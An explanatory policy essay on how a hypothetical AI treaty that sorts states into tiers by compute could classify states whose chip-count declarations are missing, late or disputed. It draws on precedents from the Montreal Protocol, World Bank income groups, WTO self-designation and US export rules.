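# Provisional classification of states in an AI treaty when verified compute data are missing, late or disputed

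## Tiers, compute data and the problem of missing figures

Provisional classification assigns a state to a treaty category before anyone has confirmed the figures that determine its category. Governments and researchers have begun to discuss international limits on artificial intelligence, and one conceivable treaty design would sort states into tiers by how much computing power they have for it. States in the same tier would have the same duties and benefits. Those in a higher tier might admit more inspectors, report more often and pay more of the costs. A state would move up a tier when its computing power reached a set threshold.

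A treaty that assigns states to tiers by compute needs a compute figure for every member, probably every year. Ordinarily, a state submits a declaration of its compute, inspectors or analysts confirm it, and the treaty's technical body (its expert organ or secretariat) applies the tier thresholds to the verified figure. If the declaration is missing or late, or fails verification, the state still needs a tier, because its duties depend on it. The tier it holds in the meantime is its provisional tier.

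Three older institutions have also had to decide what to do about countries whose figures never arrived. The International Monetary Fund and the United Nations both use national statistics to set each country's share of the money owed, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances gives some developing countries easier terms if their consumption is low enough.

### Counting AI compute

AI compute here means a state's total stock of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count would be misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the computing performance of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia.

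*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,840. The draft appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns against building superintelligent AI. TPP, a measure from American export law, is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs per second, doubled because each step counts as two operations, then multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100, that gives 495 × 2 × 16 = 15,840. An older chip with a TPP of 3,960 counts as a quarter of an H100, so 4,000 of them add 1,000 H100-equivalents to the national total.

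The conversion is attractive mainly because it is simple arithmetic, but it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Both affect how well a cluster trains a large model, so two states with equal totals may differ a good deal in what they can do.

The unit also does not settle which state the chips count towards. A data centre may stand in one country, belong to a company from another and rent its capacity to customers in a third. American regulators have recently shifted their focus from where chips are located towards who uses them. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a law-firm note, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other states access to more than 12 million TPP. That threshold equals about 758 H100-equivalents,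 at 15,840 TPP each. A treaty could also count chips by user, or it could count all those on a state's territory. Either rule would work, but until the parties choose one, two honest officials could file very different declarations for the same country.

### Why sort states by compute

A state's stock of chips matters because it determines how quickly the state could carry out a large training run, the process that produces an AI model. The size of a run is measured in total operations (FLOP), and the size of a chip stock in operations per second. Under the draft on If Anyone Builds It, parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that threshold, and 30,000 would take a little over nine hours. Real training is well below the rated speed, but the ratio between the two times stays the same as long as the chips in the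 larger stock can work together.

Chips are also physical objects that pass through customs and draw a lot of electricity, so they are easier to count than algorithms or talent. Fairness is another argument for tiers based on compute, since a country with a few hundred chips at its universities has little reason to host a standing inspection team.

The calculation above also supports the strongest objection to national tiers. If 30,000 chips could in principle finish a forbidden run within a day or so, then a state well below any plausible threshold could still be dangerous, and a treaty that exempted the lowest tier would miss that risk. A national total also doesn't show whether the chips are in one cluster or spread across four hundred hospitals. National tiers therefore look better suited to allocating inspections, reporting and costs than to setting the danger threshold, which probably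 has to apply to individual clusters and training runs. A treaty could well use both approaches.

### Treaty proposals and diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are some way from either. The most watched talks are between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the two agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Much of the content is still undecided. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in *The Straits Times* article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text even defines an incident. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

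Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Neither that article nor Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports anything that involves counting chips. According to Rediff, the one specific result US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI.

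On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders signed at its launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. They want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". But those thresholds concern what an AI system can do, and the Call gives no numbers for them. The Call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

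The United Nations' next steps are an informal General Assembly meeting on 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The separate UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of how quickly such talks move. In November 2026 the participating states gave themselves two more years to work out a possible accord and did not commit to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

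For actual treaty language one has to turn to private drafts. The one on If Anyone Builds It is detailed, though its drafters stress that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. Its limits attach to activities and equipment:

- Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train an existing model.
- They would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency before starting them.
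- Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force they would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that they have declared to the agency.

In the five articles that cover the treaty's purpose, definitions, agency, training limits and chips, these duties apply equally to every party, however many chips it holds. National size matters only for the agency's budget, which uses the UN's scale of contributions with a floor and a ceiling. One provisional measure allows the agency's head to change a technical threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the agency's Executive Council approves it. The articles contain no equivalent measure for the standing of a particular state.

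Adding national tiers would create a classification problem when data are missing, because the other parties could not tell which rules applied to a party that failed to report. The draft's uniform duties avoid this problem, since a party that fails to declare a cluster has broken a known rule.

### The Diffusion Rule: country tiers without measured compute

The United States once sorted most of the world into tiers for AI chips. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export regulation known as the Diffusion Rule. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies and partners could buy without restriction. Buyers in most other countries could together obtain the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics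 processors, the most common type of AI chip) per country, or 100,000 if their government signed a security arrangement with Washington. Tight restrictions on "countries of concern" remained.

These groups were based on a country's relations with the United States and how far Washington trusted its controls, not on how much compute it had. The chip numbers were ceilings on future purchases, and officials used paperwork to measure progress towards them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, explained that exports would count against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025. Chips already in the country did not count, nor did orders of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs or chips for companies that had earned a special trusted status.

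Suppose a country already had 40,000 advanced GPUs at the end of 2024, and twenty of its universities and hospitals then ordered 1,500 each. It would have 70,000 chips, but its tally would be zero. That may be tolerable for an export control, which is meant to limit new supply, but the tally would be useless as a measure of national compute.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the formal repeal followed on 19 November 2026. *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, an ABC News article, quotes a European Commission spokesperson who complained that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status". Governments seem to mind the label as well as the cap, which matters for any treaty that classifies states.

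Since then American officials have tried other ways of sorting. *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a draft, withdrawn in March 2026, that tied conditions to the planned size of each buyer's installation. These ranged from quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to talks between governments for 200,000 or more held by one organisation in one country. The regulation of November 2026 singles out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for a licence requirement because officials see a high risk that chips will leak from there to China. None of these schemes relied on a figure for how much compute a country had, so they offer little guidance for cases where that figure is missing.

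### Why figures go missing

Some governments lack compute figures because they have never asked their data centres what they hold, and smuggled chips do not appear in customs statistics. Malaysia may be an example. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a minor outlet's report of a plan, but it suggests that one of the countries at the centre of the chip trade had no routine count. To declare compute, governments first need domestic systems that oblige companies to report it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, made a similar point to the American broadcaster VOA about the reporting that both governments would need for the US–China incident channel.

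War can leave a state unable to provide verified compute data that it could once supply. The state's statisticians may have fled, inspectors may be unable to travel, and a data centre may stand on territory the government no longer controls.

In other cases the government has the figure but withholds it. Armed forces and intelligence services will not want to publish the size of their computing facilities. Even a civilian total is sensitive between rivals, because it would show Washington, for instance, how well its export controls are working. Companies also want secrecy, because the number of chips in a building gives competitors a fair idea of capacity and costs. A national total normally hides each firm's figure, but in a small state with one large operator it reveals that operator's.

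Ordinary causes will probably be common too, such as an official missing the deadline or filing in the wrong unit. A state may also file on time and still have no usable figure, because inspectors found undeclared chips or could not enter a building. The technical body then has a declared figure that it cannot rely on, and possibly a second figure from its own analysts.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a state cannot report its compute data or will not, since a government with something to hide can blame a failing statistics office. The American regulation of November 2026 does not distinguish between the two. If a foreign data centre shows a "refusal or inability" to supply enough information about its customers, the exporter must treat it as a warning sign. It is unclear whether a treaty among sovereign states could adopt such a blunt rule.

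### State A

Suppose a hypothetical treaty counts all AI chips on a state's territory, whoever owns or rents them, and has three tiers. States with fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents are in Tier 1, which has the lightest duties. Those with at least 100,000 but fewer than 1 million are in Tier 2, and those with 1 million or more are in Tier 3. State A's last verified figure, 30,000, is two years old, and the state has reported nothing since.

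Carry-forward, which means using the last available figure unchanged, puts State A in Tier 1. That is right unless its stock has more than tripled in two years, which a single project could achieve. Under the Diffusion Rule, one trusted company could have bought up to 320,000 advanced GPUs for one country over two years, more than three times the lower threshold if each counts as one H100. Equally, State A may have built nothing and just be two years late in filing a form.

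The technical body can err in either direction. If State A now has 200,000 H100-equivalents and stays in Tier 1, it is under-classified, and a large stock of chips escapes the checks meant for it. If it still has 30,000 and the technical body moves it to Tier 2, it is over-classified, and a country with perhaps a handful of qualified officials takes on the inspections and costs of a much bigger one. The treaty could also set a default tier in advance for any state without usable data, so that the technical body would not have to guess. State A would then be placed in the same tier whether it was hiding a new data centre or had lost its statistics office in a war.

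## The trigger and the choice of default tier

Before assigning State A a default tier, the technical body must establish that it has no usable compute figure for that state, following the same procedure it uses for every other state. Without a uniform procedure, it may give a well-liked government another six months to produce its records but move an unpopular one up a tier within a week.

The procedure would probably be used often. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change must submit national climate plans and progress reports. According to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026), 45 countries, about a quarter of the members, still had no new plan in July 2026, when the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee, which follows up on missing submissions, met. Governments may delay a climate plan, which is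 a political commitment, for reasons that wouldn't apply to a count of chips, but routine reports are often late too. In September 2025, 37 countries still owed one or more mandatory transparency reports (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2025). The drafters of a widely ratified AI treaty should probably plan for dozens of missing figures a year.

### From the deadline to a formal finding

If the treaty counts chips as of 31 December and sets a reporting deadline of 31 March, that deadline should bind every party. The Paris Agreement's rules are softer. They let the least developed countries and small island developing states file much of their information at their own discretion, according to *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* from the UNFCCC, the UN's climate change body. That is reasonable for emissions, because most of these countries emit very little, but it would be a bad rule for compute, because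 the UN counts Singapore, a large data-centre hub, among the small island developing states.

The treaty also needs a data cut-off date, say 31 May. A declaration that arrives in April or May is late but still counts towards that year's tiers, and anything later has to wait. The World Bank uses a similar calendar, sorting economies into four groups every 1 July by the previous year's national income per person. According to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country then stays in its group until the following 30 June, even if its income data change.

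A fixed cut-off gives everyone a year of certainty, but better data can arrive just after it. Revisions can be large enough to change a country's classification. In July 2026 Togo moved up an income group mainly because a census had cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its income per head (World Bank, *Who moves up and why?*, 2026).

Between the two dates the technical body checks whether each declaration is complete enough to use. In 2025 the World Bank left Ethiopia out of its income groups because its economists could not settle on an average exchange rate for converting the country's income into dollars, according to Getachew (2025), *WB Ethiopia office points to incongruences in parallel and official forex rates*. A chip count could be similarly hard to convert into H100-equivalents. If State A declares 150,000 AI chips without naming the models, it may have 150,000 H100-equivalents,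 which would put it in Tier 2, or it may have older chips with a quarter of an H100's performance, which would amount to 37,500 and put it in Tier 1.

The completeness test should therefore be a checklist that any clerk could apply:

- the model and number of chips at each site
- the date of the count
- whether the total includes military facilities

If officials could also fail a declaration because it looked suspicious, they would be ruling on its accuracy before the state could answer.

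When a declaration is missing or fails this test, the technical body sends the state a notice in April. The notice should name the missing item, the deadline for supplying it and the tier the state will be placed in if nothing arrives. The OECD's aid committee did something similar for Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean that had become too rich for the committee's list of aid recipients. OECD's *DAC List of ODA Recipients* records that the committee postponed its decision to October 2025, asked for reliable income data by 1 July, and said it would propose removing Montserrat if the data confirmed high-income status.

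The same letter should offer help. The Paris committee, which describes itself as non-adversarial and non-punitive, has produced a guide to meeting the reporting duties that draws on the difficulties governments described to it (UNFCCC, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, 2026). A guide would not help State A much if it has nobody to count chips, but the technical body could send people to do it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and set up security cameras, because this needs no new technology.

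If the cut-off passes without a usable figure, the technical body itself should make a formal finding, because a vote among governments would tend to follow alliances. The finding records the year, the reason, the provisional tier and what the state must supply to end that status. Help can continue afterwards, since two months is too short for a government to build a national count from nothing.

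The finding should also be easy to lift. UNFCCC's *PAICC17 Meeting Report* (2026) records that in July 2026 the Paris committee decided that the issues it had raised with one party were resolved and asked the secretariat to notify that party. UNFCCC's *PAICC 16 Meeting Report* records that a senior UN climate lawyer credited the committee with resolving 50 of the cases it opened in 2025. The think tank C2ES (2026) counted roughly 59 still pending in August 2026. These numbers are fairly encouraging, although some of the reports would presumably have been submitted without the committee.

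### Missing, late and disputed figures

If the technical body made the same finding for missing, late and disputed figures, it would throw away information it has.

When no new data have arrived, the technical body has only old data and its own estimates. The parties need a default tier for this case.

A late declaration contains a figure that nobody has checked. Suppose the default for State A is Tier 2, and in June it declares 30,000 H100-equivalents, which would put it in Tier 1. If the technical body moved it to Tier 1 immediately, any state could escape the default by filing a convenient number the day after the cut-off. It seems better to accept a late figure immediately when it puts the state in the default tier or a higher one, and to wait for verification when it points to a lower tier. The wait should be short, because otherwise a state whose only fault was filing a week late would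 carry Tier 2 duties for a year.

In a dispute, the first step is to check whether the competing figures fall in different tiers. If State A declares 30,000 and the technical body's analysts estimate 60,000, both figures are in Tier 1 and the state's classification can stand while the dispute continues. If State A declares 80,000 and the analysts estimate 130,000, the tier depends on how the dispute is resolved. The finding should then identify the buildings or shipments that account for the gap, so that State A knows what it has to explain.

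A state whose declaration is disputed should not be given the default tier for missing data. If that default is Tier 1, a government facing an estimate of 130,000 could get a lower tier by withdrawing its declaration. The parties could prevent this with a rule that no state may lower its tier by withdrawing a disputed figure.

### Telling inability from refusal

The technical body also has to record why the figure is missing, because penalties make sense only for governments that could have filed. The Paris committee starts by asking governments for the reason. Changemakr Asia reported that 12 of the 45 countries without a climate plan had ignored the committee's repeated attempts to find out why, and that the committee planned to invite them to its next meeting. An unanswered letter is weak evidence that a government could have filed, however, because in a small foreign ministry the person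 who would have replied may have left.

An offer of technical help is a better test of whether a government can't count its chips or is hiding some. A government that really can't count them loses little by letting technicians do it, and may end up in a lower tier, while one with a hidden data centre would rather refuse. The offer has to be specific, such as a visit to four named sites in the second week of May at the treaty's expense, because almost any government can accept a vague offer of "capacity building" and then do nothing about it.

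The pattern of missing data can also suggest why they are missing. If State A reports nineteen data centres in detail and omits the twentieth, a weak statistics office is an unlikely explanation. The same is true if a government charges data centres a special electricity tariff but says it doesn't know where they are. If a state blames a war or an earthquake, others can easily check the claim because such events are visible from outside.

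The technical body will sometimes misjudge whether a state is cooperating. A state at war may turn technicians away for their own safety, while a government hiding an important site could welcome them and show them four university clusters instead. The body should therefore probably record what the state did, such as declining a dated offer, without judging its motives.

The parties can attach consequences to the refusal to cooperate itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that treaty drafters could define such a refusal as a procedural violation. The technical body would then not need to know what the refusal conceals. Whether anyone may infer a larger stock of chips from it is a separate question of evidence. It seems fair to treat a state as refusing if it neither accepts nor declines a second offer and no visible emergency explains this.

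### The lowest tier, the last tier or the next one up

Rough numbers help illustrate the effects of different defaults. Suppose Tier 1 duties place a burden of 1 unit a year on a state and Tier 2 duties a burden of 4, counting money, staff time and the nuisance of inspections. State A knows how many chips it has, but the other parties don't.

With the lowest tier as the default, a silent State A pays 1. If it has 200,000 H100-equivalents and belongs in Tier 2, silence saves it 3 a year. If it has 30,000, it pays 1 whether or not it reports, and since counting chips takes some work, it has a slight reason not to report. The default helps poor countries with few officials, but it is unfair to honest Tier 2 states, which pay 4 while a silent state with as much compute pays 1. It also has the absurd result that a country with 5 million H100-equivalents could drop from Tier 3 to Tier 1 by ceasing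 to report.

Keeping each state in its last verified tier removes that absurdity. It also suits a country whose statistics office has collapsed but whose stock has barely changed. But State A's last verified tier is Tier 1, so its incentives are the same as before. A government could have 30,000 H100-equivalents verified in spring, start building in summer and never file again. The error from carrying the old figure forward would grow with its stock.

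On the treaty's first day, no party has a last verified tier. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach that first locates all the chips at one point in time, for instance through self-reports and physical inspections, and then monitors them. Until that first count is finished, a treaty with national tiers would need some other default.

Placing a state that does not file in the tier above its last one reverses the incentive for small states. If State A had 30,000 H100-equivalents, it would pay 4 a year instead of 1 for not filing, which gives it a good reason to file. With 200,000, it would pay 4 either way and no longer profit from not filing. The other parties gain the most, as they are less likely to overlook a growing stock of chips. The rule hurts governments that would file if they could. If a country lost its statistics office in a war, its treaty costs would quadruple, and small countries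 might reasonably decline to join on those terms.

This default also fails when a state has moved up by more than one tier. If State A has 2 million H100-equivalents and Tier 3 costs, say, 10, State A saves 6 a year by not reporting and being placed in Tier 2. A state already in Tier 3 cannot be moved higher, so the default puts no pressure on the countries with the most chips. An expiry date on the provisional tier would limit how long these errors lasted but would not remove them.

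### Secrecy and the size of the penalty

So far the example has counted only the burden of State A's duties, but some governments would also accept heavier duties to keep their compute figures secret. Suppose State A belongs in Tier 1 and values secrecy at 5 units a year. Under a Tier 2 default, staying silent adds 3 units to its burden, so it stays silent and gains 2 units overall. Under a Tier 1 default, silence adds no burden, so it stays silent and gains the full 5.

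A state's yearly gain from not reporting is the cost of complying with its true tier, minus the cost of complying with the default tier, plus the value it places on secrecy. A penalty larger than that gain makes reporting the better choice.

| True tier | Default tier | Gain from silence if secrecy is worth 0 | Gain from silence if secrecy is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Tier 1 | 0 | 5 |
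| Tier 1 | Tier 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Tier 2 | Tier 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Tier 2 | Tier 2 | 0 | 5 |

For the state that truly belongs in Tier 2 and values secrecy at 5, reporting carries a burden of 9, with 4 from duties and 5 from lost secrecy. It will report only if silence carries a burden greater than 9. Under a low default, duties account for 1 of that, so the penalty must exceed 8. Under a high default, duties account for 4, so the penalty must exceed 5. Raising the default only shifts 3 units of the burden from the penalty to the duties.

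A high default tier applies automatically, while a penalty needs a finding of fault and probably a vote, which the state's allies can block. The high default is therefore more dependable. But it applies equally to states that can't report and states that refuse to, while a penalty can spare those that can't if the technical body has separated inability from refusal.

The penalty also has to recur, because a single fine of 8 deters one year of silence, but a government that expects to stay silent for five years would gain 40.

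The other parties will not know how much State A values secrecy, and State A has no reason to tell them. A great power with large military computing facilities may value secrecy more than any fee that governments would agree to in a treaty. In that case, the parties would need another form of pressure, such as suspending treaty benefits, or a way to let the state report less.

A worse side effect of a heavy penalty for silence is that it makes lying more attractive. If State A has 200,000 H100-equivalents, it can declare 30,000, pay 1 and keep its secret. It gains 8 by lying, so if inspectors have a one-in-five chance each year of catching it, the fine for a false declaration has to exceed 40 to deter it. If the parties raise the penalty for silence but not the penalty for false declarations, they will get more declarations but may learn less from them.

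### Leaving the state unclassified

The technical body could also decline to assign a tier, as the World Bank has done with income groups. The Bank stopped classifying Venezuela, then an upper-middle-income country, in July 2021 for lack of data, and Ethiopia in July 2025 because of the exchange-rate problem. It classified both again on 1 July 2026. Ethiopia is now low income and Venezuela lower-middle income, one step below its last known group, according to Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status* (2026). A list that the American College of Gastroenterology (2026) updated that month also has Venezuela as lower-middle income.

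During the gap, organisations that rely on the Bank's groups had to choose their own default. The OECD kept Venezuela among the upper-middle-income countries on its aid list and marked it as an "estimated placement". ESMO, Europe's main society of cancer doctors, also classed it as upper-middle income in its *Developing Countries List*, which took effect in January 2026. For Ethiopia, Trinity College Dublin used "historical classifications" in its *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26*. ACPE, the American accreditor of pharmacy degrees, sorts countries into tiers A, B and C, but left the tier blank for both Venezuela and Ethiopia in its *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026).

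Leaving the classification blank could also hurt the countries. Getachew wrote that it could make it harder for Ethiopia to get foreign finance. An economist quoted by Capital Ethiopia (2025) took the blank as a sign of "short-term instability caused by reforms and external debt pressures".

The World Bank can leave a country unclassified because, as its staff have written, a change of income group does not directly affect whether a country can use the Bank's resources, which also depends on other criteria. Ethiopia stayed on the list for the Bank's cheapest loans throughout its unclassified year.

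In an AI treaty, a state's tier would determine its duties. If an unclassified State A has no duties, it has even less reason to report than under a Tier 1 default. If it does have duties, the parties have created a fourth tier and still have to decide what those duties are. "Unclassified" might be tolerable for a few weeks while the technical body finishes its checks and the previous duties stay in force. As a lasting default, it would leave each government to decide how to treat State A.

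### Letting states choose their own tier

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. The WTO agreements do not define the term, although the status brings benefits such as preferential market access and more time to meet some obligations. About three-quarters of the 164 members had the status in February 2022, according to *Status of Developing Countries* (2022) by Japan's trade ministry, METI.

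In February 2019 the United States proposed four criteria to limit which WTO members could claim developing-country status (Monicken 2019, *U.S. proposes categories to prevent WTO self-designation as developing*). Within days China, India, South Africa and Venezuela defended self-declaration as a fundamental WTO rule (Raja 2019, *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries*). Members have been unable to agree on a reform, and special rights have been shifting away from the self-declared group (The Loop, *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*).

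Cui (2008), in *Who Are the Developing Countries in the WTO?*, argued that self-designation gives even the countries that benefit from it "little certainty". One reason is that if a government can give itself a status, the governments that grant the benefits have a strong incentive to decide for themselves whom to favour.

Self-designation as the default for AI compute would work much like defaulting to the lowest tier, because State A could choose Tier 1 and pay 1 however much compute it held. The main attraction of self-designation is that governments find it easy to accept, since no one else classifies them. But honest governments would lose out, and once enough large states had chosen Tier 1, the others would probably stop treating the choice as meaningful.

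A state could place itself in Tier 3 and accept the heaviest duties without giving an exact compute figure. Rivals would learn only that it had at least 1 million H100-equivalents, which they already know about the biggest AI powers. This would partly ease the secrecy problem for states at the top, which a Tier 2 default can't do. Inspectors would still see individual sites, so it wouldn't suit a government that wants to hide those.

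### A split default

The parties can apply some of a tier's duties without the others. Under a split default, a silent State A would take on Tier 2's reporting and access duties while its payments and other obligations stayed at Tier 1. Suppose Tier 2 costs 3 units more than Tier 1, with 1 for reports and visits and 2 for everything else. A silent State A's total cost would then be 2 units.

This is a fairly good deal for a government that can't count its own chips. It pays 1 extra instead of 3, and because inspectors count its chips, it may be back in the right tier by the next cut-off. Officials in a small country would still have to host the inspectors, and data-centre companies would worry about what the inspectors saw.

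If State A belongs in Tier 2, it saves 2 a year by staying silent, so on paper the split default deters it less than a full Tier 2 default would. But both the saving and the secrecy end once inspectors find out how many chips it has. Secrecy was the reason a state might stay silent under either of the simpler defaults, and the split default removes that secrecy without anyone having to estimate what it was worth.

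All of this depends on inspectors having access. Scher and Thiergart warn that compute monitoring may be politically difficult because it needs so much access, although they think export controls could help by concentrating chips in fewer countries. The number of countries would also be a problem for the technical body, which could not inspect forty non-reporting states in a year. It would have to start with those where shipments or electricity use suggested growth, and in some countries it might not know which buildings to visit.

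If a government refused access under the split default, it would bear only its Tier 1 obligations, so refusal has to lead to the full Tier 2 duties and the penalty. With that rule, a split default looks like the best starting point for a first missing figure. For a state already in Tier 3, where the access duties can't go any higher, the penalty alone has to discourage refusal. If a war kept inspectors out, State A would pay its Tier 1 dues and owe the technical body a visit that could not take place.

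## Time limits on a provisional tier under the Montreal Protocol

A split default with no end date could keep State A on light duties for a decade while the technical body waited for permission to visit. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, had a similar worry in the early 1990s. Dozens of developing countries had joined without reporting how much of these chemicals they used, so nobody could be sure which qualified for the treaty's easier terms. In 1994 the parties agreed that such countries could have those terms for up to two years.

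### Article 5 status

The easier terms come from Article 5 of the Protocol. A country qualifies if it counts as a developing country and consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main CFCs, once common in fridges and spray cans, and the halons used in fire extinguishers. The treaty doesn't define "developing country", so the parties adopted a list in 1989. They weight each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, much as analysts weight chips by speed to get H100-equivalents. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). A country of 10 million people could consume just under 3,000 weighted tonnes a year and keep its Article 5 status.

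Article 5 status brought two valuable benefits. Other countries had to end their consumption of the main CFCs by January 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential, while Article 5 countries could delay the controls by ten years. Article 5 countries could also get money from the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up the chemicals and set up the offices that run the programme. A developing country above the limit for Article 5 status got neither benefit and had to pay into the Fund.

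Applying a limit per head requires consumption and population figures. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff in Nairobi, could take population from UN estimates, but consumption had to come from governments. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that 51 developing countries were overdue by 1994 in reporting their baseline data, the figures against which the treaty measures later cuts. The Multilateral Fund could not wait for these data because it had to know which countries would receive money and which would pay.

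At first the Secretariat made its own estimates, and a group of experts reviewed some of the countries close to the limit. An estimate could also put a country above the limit. In 1995 five developing countries were above it, and one of them, the United Arab Emirates, had not submitted even its baseline data.

### The rule of 1994

The text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5* (the fifth decision of the parties' sixth meeting) turned this practice into a rule with conditions:

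- The Secretariat classifies a developing country temporarily, as inside or outside Article 5, on the information it has. It encourages the country to ask for help with its data from the Executive Committee, which runs the Fund, and the Implementation Committee, ten governments that deal with breaches of the treaty.
- Temporary Article 5 status lasts for two years from the decision. After that a country without data loses it, unless it has sought help from the two committees, in which case it can keep the status for up to two more years.
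- Once the Executive Committee has approved a country's phase-out programme and the money to strengthen its ozone office, the country has one year to report its base-year data. If it misses that deadline it loses the status, unless a Meeting of the Parties decides otherwise.

The rest of the decision covers what happens to money, contributions and past years once data arrive or change.

The condition for the extension is weak because a country only has to have sought help, not used it. The one-year deadline partly makes up for this, but it starts only when the Executive Committee approves the money. A country whose programme is approved after six months must report by month eighteen. Another country that writes to both committees, then takes three years to finish its application, can stay in Article 5 for the full four years. The rule therefore favours the slower country, which is presumably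 not what the drafters wanted.

The two-year limit also ran from the date of the decision, so it expired in 1996, and the longest extension expired in 1998. Read literally, the rule gave no provisional period to a country that joined in 2001. A treaty that expects new members should start the time limit when each state joins or first misses a report.

### How far the parties enforced it

Mauritania is the one early case in which the threat of losing Article 5 status clearly worked. It had failed for years to supply its baseline data, and the Implementation Committee recommended that the parties withdraw the status. Mauritania sent the figures within days, when the parties were about to decide. Since it produced them so quickly, it could probably have filed earlier, although the figures may have been estimates, which the Protocol allows.

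Under the text of the rule, a country loses its status automatically unless the parties vote otherwise. In Mauritania's case, the loss instead depended on a decision by the parties, who were about to decide on a recommendation from the Committee. That procedure gives friendly governments a chance to object.

In 2002, eight years after the rule, 13 countries with temporary Article 5 status had still reported no data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/14* lists them: Cambodia, Cape Verde, Djibouti, Liberia, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Suriname and Vanuatu. Read literally, the rule had ended every temporary status by 1998, so the parties appear not to have enforced it.

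The 13 countries may not have overstayed the time limit, because the parties acknowledged that many of them had joined only recently. If the limit runs from the date of joining, a country that joined in late 2001 still had about a year left. But the others may have joined earlier, and any that joined before late 1998 would have used up the extension too. The decision gives no joining dates, so it is not enough on its own to determine how many had overstayed.

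The parties declared the 13 countries in breach of their reporting duties, urged them to work with the Fund's agencies, and asked the Implementation Committee to review them again at its next meeting. They didn't mention the two-year limit or threaten any country's status. Twelve of the 13 had already received help with collecting data, so on the face of it some of them might have been open to the same treatment as Mauritania.

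A year later, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/17*, the parties noted that Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had reported data, which allowed the Secretariat to remove the word "temporary" from their status. Cape Verde, São Tomé and Príncipe, Somalia and Guinea-Bissau, which was new to the list, had sent nothing. Djibouti, Liberia, Micronesia, Palau and Vanuatu appear in neither group. These five had probably sent some data by then, since the second group consists of temporarily classified countries that had reported none.

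In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/18* of 2004, the parties named only Afghanistan and the Cook Islands, which had both joined recently. They took one more decision on new members in 2005, and the index in the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance with data reporting obligations* lists none after that. By July 2026 no party had any annual data outstanding for 2023 or earlier, so all 13 countries on the 2002 list had reported by then.

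The time limit may have mattered less as a rule than as something the Committee could cite. Strictly enforcing it would have subjected Somalia, after a decade of civil war, to full controls and a bill from the Multilateral Fund, and neither seems likely to have produced the missing data.

### The reporting record now

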